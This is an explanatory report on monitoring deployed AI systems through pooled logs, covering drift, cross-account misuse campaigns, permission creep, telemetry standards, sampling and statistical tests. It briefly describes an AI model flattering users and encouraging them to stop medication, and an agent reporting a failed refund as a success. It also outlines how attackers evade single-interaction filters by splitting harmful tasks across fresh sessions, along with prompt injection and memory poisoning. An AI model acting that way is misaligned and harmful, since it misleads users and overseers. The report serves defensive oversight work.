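# Detecting drift, jailbreak campaigns and permission creep from the pooled logs of AI systems

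## What can be seen across many AI interactions that cannot be seen in one?

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what those systems do after release, and analysts search the records for failures and misuse. A single conversation is enough to reveal some problems, such as a chatbot inventing a court case or explaining how to build a weapon. Others appear only in the combined records of thousands or millions of conversations. For example, a model may give wrong answers slightly more often than it did last month. A thousand accounts with no visible connection may belong to one operator. An AI assistant in a company may have gained, one approval at a time, far more access to data than its work requires.

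Such a search is still needed when a system has been tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that most of these tests take place in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found that the field still lacks settled methods and a common terminology.

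### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from software engineering. Telemetry means the records that a running system automatically sends out about what it does. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for such records, and its *Observability primer* divides them into logs (time-stamped messages), metrics (numbers for a whole period, such as an error rate) and traces (ordered records of every step in serving one request). If someone asks an AI system to move a meeting, the trace might include a call to the language model, a calendar look-up, a second model call and the email that went out.

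An interaction is one exchange with an AI system. It can be as short as a question and its answer, or as long as a task that takes hours. A session is a connected series of interactions by one user or one agent, and an agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending email. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe the agent's work as a loop of perception, reasoning and action that repeats until the agent reaches its goal. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.)

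Analysts who pool many records usually divide them into slices, each made up of records that share a property, such as model version, language or product. They then compare each slice with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. A count of failures means little without a baseline, but participants in the NIST workshops said current practice has gaps in setting baselines and in deciding how large a deviation should trigger a review.

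### Review of single interactions

Traditional safeguards deal with one interaction at a time. An input filter scores what the user sends, an output filter scores what the model writes, and the system can block the exchange if either score is too high. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such filters for Claude, its family of models. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules, which permit help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with chemical weapons.

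People also read conversations, though seldom many of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring of clinical AI as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". It cites a review that found only 9% of the AI healthcare tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register had a plan for surveillance after release.

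When interactions are reviewed one at a time, a filter can stop a harmful answer before it reaches anyone, and a human reader can weigh context that the filter misses. But a filter reduces each interaction to a number, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A provider can combine those numbers for each user, but if every step in a harmful pattern scores close to zero, the average over the steps will also be close to zero. People cannot read everything the filters let through, because there is too much of it and reading it would intrude on users' privacy.

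Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists real-time filters separately from monitoring that goes "beyond single prompts and individual accounts".

### Three reasons why one interaction may not be enough

One interaction can fail to reveal a problem because the problem is a rate, a relation between interactions, or a total that builds up over time.

Drift and the hallucination rate can be measured only across many interactions. Drift is a change over time in what users send, how the system behaves, or how well a detector works. The hallucination rate is the share of answers, or of factual claims, that are false or unsupported but that the model states as fact. We cannot tell from one false answer whether a model fails once in a hundred conversations or slightly more often.

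Suppose that failures rise from 1.0% to 1.3% of conversations after an update. A reviewer who reads 200 conversations a day would find an average of 2 failures a day before the update and 2.6 after it, but the daily count varies by more than that difference. The reviewer would find three or more failures on about one day in three at the old rate and about one day in two at the new rate, so a single day's count is poor evidence of whether the rate has changed.

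With enough conversations, a rise in the failure rate can be distinguished from chance, because the number of extra failures grows in proportion to the number of conversations, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. For rare failures, this variation is typically about the square root of the expected count.

| Conversations | Failures expected at 1.0% | Failures expected at 1.3% | Typical chance variation at 1.0% |
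|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one day of reading) | 2 | 2.6 | about 1.4 |
| 10,000 (fifty days of reading) | 100 | 130 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | about 100 |

After fifty days the reviewer would have fair grounds for suspicion, but users would have had the worse model all that time. In a count over one million conversations, the 3,000 extra failures are thirty times the usual variation, so chance is no longer a serious explanation. The calculation assumes that failures occur independently, which is untrue if, say, a broken search tool causes them in bursts. It also assumes that the failures are counted correctly, but since nobody reads a million conversations, a program has to detect them, and it makes mistakes.

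An overall rate can also hide a much larger change in one part of the traffic. If one language makes up 3% of the traffic, and its failure rate jumps from 1% to 11% while every other language stays at 1%, the overall rate rises only to 1.3%, even though the product has become unreliable for speakers of that language. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) argues that recording each use of a model in hospitals, with its inputs, outputs and outcomes, lets analysts follow a shift through particular groups of patients or care settings.

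Reading a single interaction more closely may not help at all in detecting a campaign, which is a set of interactions that one operator runs for one purpose, often over many accounts. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with false clicks. The click is identical in both cases, and the difference lies in how many other clicks there are, how alike they are, and where they lead.

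Some real cases of misuse cannot be seen in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which presents a tool for grouping conversations by topic, mentions a network of spam accounts in which no individual conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of dating apps whose deception was not visible inside any exchange.

In experiments reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a standard monitor, which scores one agent's context at a time, caught misuse spread across many accounts only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. A monitor that compared related records from different accounts caught the misuse about 30% earlier. The traffic was simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to a live service. The standard monitor's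 weakness probably does, because it scores each context without evidence from other accounts' records.

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of an agent's access rights beyond what its work needs. Suppose an agent that answers customers' email gets access to the order records in January, the refund system in April and the full list of customers' addresses in July. A manager has a sensible reason to approve each request, and a reviewer who examined any one of them would find nothing wrong. But by July the agent can read personal data, pay out money and write to strangers, and nobody has considered that combination as a whole.

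Users can also collect the parts of something harmful in separate sessions, keeping the results of each while the agent starts afresh. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this with two harmful tasks on nine models, in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a scoring list. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when the model received the whole task in one prompt, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. For some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, separation made no meaningful difference. Two tasks give only weak support for a general estimate, but they are enough to show that some models refuse less when no session contains the whole task.

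Averaging over a million conversations reveals a small general rise in failures, but it would hide a slow accumulation by one user, because most of what such a user does is harmless. Isak and Dressman warn that averaging dilutes exactly the rare items that matter. Their detector instead keeps a running inventory of what each user has obtained, which harmless sessions leave unchanged.

### Older fields that pool their records

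Drug safety monitoring is the closest precedent for work on rates. In 1961 an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* about thalidomide. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, he had observed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. One doctor could notice that thirteenfold increase, but a doctor seeing only one practice's patients would almost certainly have missed a rise from 1.5% to 2%.

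Reporting of side effects became systematic after the disaster, and the World Health Organization began an international monitoring programme in 1968. *Texting-Based Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Ensure Patient Safety* recounts that regulators came to accept that rare reactions are discovered in ordinary use and not in clinical trials. The organization's database, VigiBase, now collects case reports from more than 150 national centres, according to *Unmasking the risk*.

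*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with reports from the public replacing or supplementing the provider's own telemetry. The proposal is modelled on the US system for vaccines, in which officials look for side effects that people report more often than a baseline rate would suggest. The paper argues that many similar bad experiences may indicate a fault in the system, even though a single one need not. Public complaints served a similar purpose by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But complaints spread most easily when a fault is widespread and makes for an entertaining post,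 so complaints about a failure that affects a small share of users may not spread.

Fraud detection relies largely on how transactions relate to one another. A bank can learn little from one small card payment, but twenty small payments in twenty shops within an hour can suggest fraud, especially when they differ from the cardholder's usual habits. AI providers have adopted the same technique. Anthropic, for example, compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical account usage. One participant in the NIST workshops thought that finance already had refined models of which indicators point to harm, while other sectors were still working towards them.

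Network security specialists have long had to study behaviour over time, because some intruders send out data in small volumes over a long period so that no single transfer crosses an alarm threshold. Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring AI systems continuously while they are in use, with a set procedure for responding to incidents, as security teams already do with computers. They doubt that this practice will transfer unchanged, because faults in conventional software tend to produce explicit symptoms with a known signature, while attacks on language models often cause failures that depend on context and that standard measures do not capture.

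### What pooling misses

A single very harmful interaction does not show up in an average. In the example above, one extra failure in a million conversations moves the count from 10,000 to 10,001, while chance alone moves it by about 100. The failure rate will look normal even if that conversation gives somebody working instructions for a biological weapon.

Privacy protections can have a similar effect. Anthropic built a minimum number of users or conversations into Clio so that analysts do not see topics that might identify an individual, but this also hides any danger confined to a handful of people. Volume can also limit what pooling reveals. The advantage that Brown and colleagues measured for their pooled monitor persisted but narrowed as they added very large amounts of harmless traffic. And a provider can pool only its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026)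 reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some operators use several AI models at different stages of their work, which leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

Providers therefore need to review interactions both singly and together, and one kind of review can prompt the other. In May 2026 a filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Staff investigated further because they were worried by the content and by the military institute behind the proposed work. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, and disguised where its traffic came from.

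## What has to be recorded, and how are the records joined?

An analyst who starts from one suspicious request can find related requests only if their records share a field, such as an account number. A company has to choose those fields before anything goes wrong, because it usually cannot add them to old records.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' email, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent calls a language model several times, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and, once a staff member approves, refunds the customer. The table lists what the shop would record at each step and a question it could not answer without that record.

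| Step | Fields | Question that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Time, customer account, conversation identifier | Do 500 similar requests come from one account or from 500? |
| The agent starts | Agent identifier, agent version, owner | Which agent acted, and who is responsible for it? |
| The application assembles the prompt | System-prompt version | Did behaviour change because of new instructions or a new model? |
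| The application calls the model | Provider, model requested, model that answered | Did the failures begin with a new model version? |
| The model generates text | Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit | Did somebody change a setting on the day that quality fell? |
| The agent searches the shop's documents | Document identifiers, versions and ranks | Did the model invent the answer or repeat an outdated document? |
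| The agent uses its tools | Tool name, arguments, outcome, duration | Did the refund go out, and for how much? |
| A member of staff approves | Approver, time, action approved | Did a person allow the payment, or did the agent act alone? |
| Filters score the exchange | Filter version, score, threshold, verdict | Are users sending more harmful requests, or did the filter change? |
| The customer responds | Rating or complaint, response identifier | Which of the apparently successful answers were wrong? |

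The log needs two fields for the model's name, one for the name the application requested and one for the version that responded. An application may request "gpt-4" and get its response from a dated version, "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later points "gpt-4" at a newer version, the change appears only in the second field.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives the model ahead of the user's message. The company can change it without changing the model, so it needs its own version number. If a company changes the prompt and the model on the same day, even complete records won't be enough to separate the two effects unless some of the traffic kept the old prompt or the old model. The same goes for settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

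Logs need to record document versions because a system can get worse while the model stays the same. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a faulty data pipeline refreshes a legal agent's document index with outdated case law. The agent then cites superseded rulings, and nobody notices the cause unless the logs include the index version and refresh time.

The record of a tool's outcome should come from the tool or from the program that runs it. An agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment has failed, and a log with only the agent's message would show this as a success.

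User feedback is the least representative of these records. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users respond. A rise in complaints can still be informative if users' tendency to complain stays constant, but the share of answers that draw complaints is a poor estimate of the share that are wrong.

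### Traces, spans and join keys

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one step. A span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the step that triggered it. All the spans from one request share a trace identifier. The refund might produce the following trace, with the identifier T1.

| Span | Parent | Step | Selected fields | Seconds |
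|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent run | Agent A7, version 12; conversation V3; account C88 | 41 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | Model M2; asks for the order | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | Order look-up | Order 5512; success | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Document search | Refund policy, version 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Model call | Model M2; asks for a refund of £30 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | Refund | £30; approved by employee E4; success | 28 |
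| 7 | 1 | Model call | Model M2; writes the reply, response R19 | 3 |

A join key is a field that links separate records. Suppose the customer complains the next day that the refund was too small, and the complaint form stores only the response identifier, R19. An analyst can use R19 to find span 7, then use T1 to find the other six spans. One of those is the search that returned version 9 of the refund policy. If most other complaints about refunds also lead to version 9, while most refunds without complaints used version 8, the new policy document is the likely cause.

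Other keys cover longer periods. The account identifier C88 links the customer's requests over months, V3 links the messages in one conversation, and A7 links everything the agent has done, which is needed to compare its work with the access rights it has collected.

A join can fail without producing an error. If an older version of the shop's app does not send conversation identifiers, a query that groups records by conversation will normally drop that version's traffic or lump it all together. If ten agents log in through one shared account, nobody can tell which of them paid a refund. If a tool on another company's server does not pass on the trace identifier, the record of one request splits into two unconnected traces. A simple check is to measure the share of records that have a match, separately for each product, and to treat a fall in that share as a fault.

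Honeycomb, a company that sells software for analysing telemetry, tells customers that every span in a conversation must carry the conversation identifier. This rule prevents a problem that arose in Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. Drupal's AI module put its identifiers into tags with custom prefixes, so every dashboard and debugging tool had to decode the prefixes and rebuild the conversations separately. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, one update introduced a prefix that no existing tool could read. The proposed fix was to use the standard OpenTelemetry field.

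### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for fields. They are needed because two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry records and still mean different things by "model call" (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

Token counts, for example, differ between providers. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge less for input tokens that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Holloran (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes the cached ones, while Anthropic's main input count leaves them out. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them read from a cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. If the shop switched from OpenAI to Anthropic and didn't adjust the figures, its usage for such prompts would appear to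 fall by 90%. The conventions call for the total, so somebody has to convert Anthropic's figures before pooling them.

Work on the conventions began in April 2024, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. They first covered only calls to a model and later added agents, tools, the content of messages and evaluation results. In June 2026, version 1.42 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved them to a separate repository. According to Wang, that repository had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December Holloran found that everything in it was still labelled "Development", which means that names can change.

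At least one field name seems to have changed already. In April 2026 the field for tokens written to a cache had "cache_creation" in its name, but Holloran's code from December has "cache_write" instead. A dashboard that reads only the old name would show cache writes falling to zero, even though only the software had changed. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of the software that produces their records.

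A system can also follow the conventions and still produce records that nobody can join. For a span that covers an agent's run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only two AI-specific fields, the operation type and the provider. The agent, the conversation and the requested model are required only when available. The model that answered and the temperature are only recommended, and the April list has no field for reasoning effort, so a company that wants to record it has to add its own. Even the provider field can be wrong, because many companies offer their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and the recording software may be unable to identify the company behind it.

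Prompts, answers and system instructions stay out of the records unless a developer chooses to include them. This default protects users, but during an investigation a company may know when each request took place and how long it was without knowing what it was about.

OpenTelemetry's conventions include a standard record for an evaluation result, with a score, a label, an explanation and a link to the response. A separate program performs the evaluation. This is often a judge model, which is a language model that grades the outputs of another.

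OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work that adoption takes. For each software framework, the project's engineers have to find suitable places to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. They have been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Providers are also making traces easier to export. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its Claude platform to monitoring tools they already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

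### Records for particular threats

General conventions describe what a system did, but security teams also need measurements that point to an attack. Zhang and colleagues compiled the fullest list of these so far. They divide the handling of a request into eight stages, from the user's prompt, through the choice and use of tools, to the delivery of the answer. For each of 14 threats, they name the stages at which it arises and the records ("monitoring artefacts") that could reveal it. A selection follows.

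| Threat | Proposed record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a retrieved document | Document identifiers, sources and content fingerprints | One document keeps turning up in runs that break safety rules |
| Repeated jailbreak attempts | Similarity between refused requests | A user submits many near-copies of a refused request |
| False entries in an agent's memory | Every change to the memory, and the entries used for each answer | Unsafe answers share a memory entry |
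| Manipulated ratings | Time and origin of each rating | Five-star ratings for one tool jump by 400%, all from one region |
| Copying of a model through its answers | Volume of queries and differences between them | Long runs of queries that differ by one or two words |
| Drift | Distance of new inputs from a trusted baseline, approvals of prompt changes | 80% of retrieved text suddenly comes from new or unverified sources |
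| Misuse of powerful tools | Arguments of each call, identity of the caller | A payment far above the usual amount |

Some of these signs, such as the unusual payment, are visible in a single trace, but most of the others need pooled records. A document with hidden instructions may look like any other in one session, and stand out only because it repeatedly appears before failures in unrelated sessions. For human oversight, the paper proposes measuring how often agents take high-impact actions without a recorded approval, and how soon somebody reverses those actions.

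The proposal is a position paper and reports no test of how many attacks these records would reveal or how many false alarms they would cause. Its numerical thresholds are illustrations, so a company would have to set its own from its own baseline. Most companies also cannot get some of the records. The shop, for example, cannot examine the internal state of a model it rents from a provider, or the provider's memory-allocation logs. Zhang and colleagues accept that rigorous audit logging is infeasible without access to the system's internals, and they call on cloud providers to offer controlled access to a minimal set of internal signals.

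### From collection to alert

A company can collect records at a gateway, which is a server that routes its traffic to AI models, or in the applications themselves. A gateway records the same fields for every team, including the model, delay, token count and any error, without changes to each application. It misses an agent's local planning, document searches and tool use, and any traffic that bypasses it. Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells a gateway, acknowledges these gaps. Code inside the application can record the missing steps, but each team has to install it. A company that uses both methods has to match the two records of each model call, for example by response identifier, or it will count the call twice. Neither method covers employees' use of AI through personal accounts, which participants in the NIST workshops described as an obstacle for companies.

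Holloran recommends one span that covers both a failed first attempt and its automatic retry. Otherwise the record can omit the failure and the waiting time, making the request look like one fast success.

The next step is redaction, which removes sensitive content before the records reach storage. Without it, the logs themselves can cause a leak. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel agent books a flight correctly, but the logging system stores the customer's full card number and security code as plain text. They suggest tracking the share of sensitive fields that the system masks before storage and investigating at once if that share falls.

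Redaction can also destroy the join keys. If the software deletes account names, nobody can link two requests from the same account. A common compromise is to replace each name with a code computed from the name and a secret key, so that the same account gets the same code each time. If the company changes the key every month, analysts can follow an account only within that month. The codes don't guarantee anonymity, because the times and details of activity may be enough to identify a person. Companies that search conversations on a large scale therefore add further layers of privacy protection.

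Companies often write rules to redact and rename fields in OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives, changes and forwards telemetry. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1 of the language for writing these rules and promised that existing rules would keep working in all later 1.x versions (OpenTelemetry, 2026). However, the names of the AI fields that the rules apply to are not yet stable.

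After redaction, the records usually go through both stream and batch processing. Stream processing handles each record as it arrives and keeps running totals over short periods. It can raise an alert within seconds or minutes if, for example, one account sends a hundred blocked requests in ten minutes. Batch processing works through stored records hourly or nightly. It suits slow trends because it can compare one month with another and include information that arrives late, such as complaints and grades from a judge model.

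Records from different machines arrive at different times, and their clocks may disagree. Communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant, according to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed. Parent identifiers help because they record which step started which, even if the timestamps are out of order.

Running a language model over every record would be slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend applying fixed rules to all traffic and using a language model only for high-risk or ambiguous cases. This saves time and money, but any attack the rules miss never reaches the language model.

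A company can keep the structured fields in a searchable database and the conversation text in a more restricted one, with a reference linking the two. Holloran notes that prompts often contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of tracing systems, and that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

Finally, alerts go to the system where the security team collects events from the whole company, such as logins and network traffic. If an alert contains the account, agent and trace identifiers, the team can check whether a strange request to an agent followed a strange login. The pipeline also needs protection, because an attacker who can send false telemetry might, for example, report failures for a secure software library until a coding agent starts to recommend a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the events each application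 sent with those that arrived, and recording who reads the logs.

### Sampling, retention and cost

A company with heavy traffic may not want to keep everything. A provider that handles 10 million requests a day, each producing 1 kilobyte of structured fields and 50 kilobytes of text, would accumulate about 3.7 terabytes of fields and 183 terabytes of text in a year, before backups. Participants in the NIST workshops named cost as an obstacle, especially for long agent tasks, and some thought companies might avoid monitoring because of it.

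The usual way to reduce the number of records is sampling, which means keeping only some of them. A uniform sample of 1% leaves this provider with 100,000 requests a day, which is plenty for measuring a common failure. If the failure rate rose from 1.0% to 1.3%, the sample would contain about 300 more failures each day, compared with chance variation of about 32.

The same sample can lose almost all of a small campaign. Suppose one operator sends five requests from each of 40 accounts, 200 in all. On average the sample keeps two of them, among 100,000 others, and on 13% of days it keeps none (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Analysts find campaigns by comparing requests, and sampling reduces the number of possible comparisons more than the number of requests. Each request has a 1 in 100 chance of being kept, so a given pair has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. Of the 19,900 pairs among the 200 requests, about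 two remain on average.

| What the provider keeps | Campaign requests kept, on average | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests, chosen at random | 2 of 200 | 13% |
| All requests from 1% of accounts | 2 of 200 | 67% |
| Structured fields of all requests, text of 1% | Fields of 200, text of 2 | None for the fields, 13% for the text |

Sampling whole accounts preserves the history of each chosen user, so it suits searches for slow accumulation by one person. It is worse than random sampling for finding a campaign spread over many accounts, because the sample usually misses all 40 of them. Keeping the structured fields of every request costs a fiftieth as much as keeping the text and preserves the accounts, times and tools. These fields may not be enough if the requests resemble each other only in wording. A provider could then store a compact numerical summary of each text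 as well, though this adds to the cost and may reveal some of the content.

Another option is to keep every request that a filter flags and sample the rest. This preserves the most suspicious traffic, but it does not help with a campaign whose requests all look harmless. It also distorts rates. If filters flag 1% of the 10 million requests and the provider samples 1% of the rest, it keeps 100,000 flagged requests and 99,000 others. About half of the stored requests are then flagged, so an analyst has to weight each unflagged request by 100 to recover the true rate of 1%.

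Many systems decide whether to keep a request's trace when the request starts, so the OpenTelemetry conventions recommend recording the operation, provider and requested model at that point. Filter scores and tool failures come later. A system that waits until the end can use them in its decision, but it has to hold all the records until then, which means six hours of records for an agent that works for six hours.

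The retention period for a company's records limits the search for slow changes. In the earlier example, an email agent gained new access in January, April and July. An investigator at the end of July with only 90 days of logs would see just the last approval. Deleting text sooner than structured fields reduces the risk to users and preserves the history, although some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep the text at all.

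### Agent identity in Microsoft's systems

Account identifiers are well established for people, but Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature. They mention a proposal to add agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0, the common standard by which one application gets permission to use another.

*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes the identity system Microsoft has built for agents inside its own products. An organisation manages its agents centrally in Agent 365. Each managed agent gets an Entra Agent ID, an entry in Microsoft's identity directory with named owners, a sign-in log and a risk score. Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product, uses the same identity, so it serves as the join key. A security analyst who gets an alert about an agent's tool call can look up who owns the agent and whether it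 has signed in unusually. The organisation can also send the logs to Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting security events.

Defender can monitor agents built with Microsoft's own tools and other companies' agents built with the Agent 365 development kit. The list of agents it can monitor does not include Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot, the assistants that Microsoft operates. Their activity goes into a separate audit product, Purview, and an organisation needs another connector to bring it into Sentinel.

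Agents that run on an employee's computer are harder to monitor. Defender supports four of them, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, through interfaces the agents provide. If an agent has no such interface, Defender can inspect its network traffic, but an administrator has to enable this with a separate script. In November 2026 both functions were available only in a test version of Defender.

What these products record and block also depends on licensing and settings. The features may require an additional licence, the default protection rule records suspicious actions but does not block them, and an administrator has to switch on the collection of prompt excerpts. Two organisations with the same products may therefore hold very different evidence after the same attack. An identity from one organisation's directory also does not help recognise the same operator's agents at another company.

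### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and for AI safety components in certain regulated products. Four of its articles concern logs and monitoring.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
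| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Monitor its operation, inform the provider of risks, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan |

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A shop's email agent or a general chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.

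Article 12 mostly sets out what the logs are for. They have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those contents include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention system-prompt versions, sampling or join keys, so a provider could probably comply with logs that are adequate for reconstructing a single incident but poor for comparing large numbers of interactions.

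The six-month minimum can also be too short to detect gradual changes. At the end of July, six months of logs go back only to the end of January, so the email agent's first approval could be missing. Companies may keep logs for longer, but data-protection law limits how long they can hold personal data.

Article 72 lets the provider draw on data from deployers, who often hold records of what happened after the model answered. NIST's non-binding report describes why this exchange is difficult. Developers, hosting companies and application providers each have only part of the information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Even when the law allows an exchange, the two companies can combine their logs reliably only if both have recorded a common identifier, such as the response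 ID.

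## How is a real change told apart from chance?

A team can use joined records to calculate a daily figure, such as the share of conversations that a safety filter flags. This figure varies a little from day to day even when nothing is wrong. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a score, estimate how it behaves in normal operation, and raise an alarm when a statistic computed from the scores so far passes a limit. The limit has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare.

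Suppose a provider samples 10,000 conversations a day and the filter normally flags 2.0% of them. If flags occur independently, the daily rate has a standard deviation (the usual measure of chance variation) of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. On about two days in three, the rate will be between 1.86% and 2.14%.

### The baseline

The team can take its baseline from a fixed period, such as the four weeks after a model's release, or from a rolling one, such as the latest four weeks. A fixed baseline goes out of date as new users arrive and habits change, so the team gets alarms about harmless changes. A rolling baseline adapts to those changes, but also to harmful ones. If the flag rate rose by 0.01 points a week, the average of the previous 28 days would lag about two weeks behind, so each day's rate would exceed its baseline by only 0.02 points. After two years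 the flag rate would have risen by about a point, to above 3%, but the gap would be no wider than in the second month.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated both problems with simulated groups of AI agents that learned facts by questioning one another. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms when the agents were only keeping up with a changing world. A monitor with a rolling baseline of the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms. The researchers then made one agent hostile, so that it increasingly replied with a stock phrase. The rolling monitor raised several alarms in a row when the hostile agent reached its full rate of stock replies within 10 steps, but it raised few when the increase took 800 steps, although the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

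They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that once a rolling monitor's window contains only data from after a change, the monitor raises alarms no more often than its usual false-alarm rate. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept every legitimate change and catch every slow attacker. A team can at least keep both baselines, using the rolling one for sudden changes and the fixed one for slow ones, and have a person decide when to reset the fixed one.

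AI use also varies with the calendar. Students used one study assistant most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025), based on 37.5 million conversations with the Copilot assistant, reports differences between weekdays and weekends and a February spike in questions about Valentine's Day. If the flag rate were 1.8% on weekdays and 2.5% at weekends, the average would be 2.0%, but every Saturday and Sunday would lie more than three standard deviations above it. Comparing Saturdays only with earlier Saturdays removes these false alarms, but collecting 16 Saturdays takes 16 weeks.

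### Comparing two periods

The simplest test compares two proportions. If p₁ and p₂ are the flag rates in samples of n₁ and n₂ conversations, and p is the rate in both samples together, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

gives the difference in standard deviations. Chance produces a value beyond ±2 about one time in 20 and beyond ±3 about one time in 370. For a rate of 2.00% on one day and 2.14% on the next, z is 0.7, and an unchanged system would show a gap at least that large about half the time. If the same two rates came from periods of 28 days each, z would be 3.7.

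A provider may also want to know whether the mix of traffic has changed, such as the share of conversations about coding, health or travel. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industrial monitoring of language models has settled on two standard tools. They are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities such as answer length, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the population stability index (PSI) for categories.

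The PSI is built from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is a category's share now and Q its share in the baseline, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q),

summed over the categories. It measures how much evidence against the baseline an average new observation provides. It is zero if the shares match, and it usually changes if P and Q swap places. The PSI adds the divergences in both directions, as *Metric Hub* (2026) notes, which gives

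PSI = Σ (P − Q) ln(P/Q).

A common rule of thumb, quoted in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as no substantial change and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. This rule is poor at detecting changes in rare failures. If the flag rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the PSI would be only 0.014.

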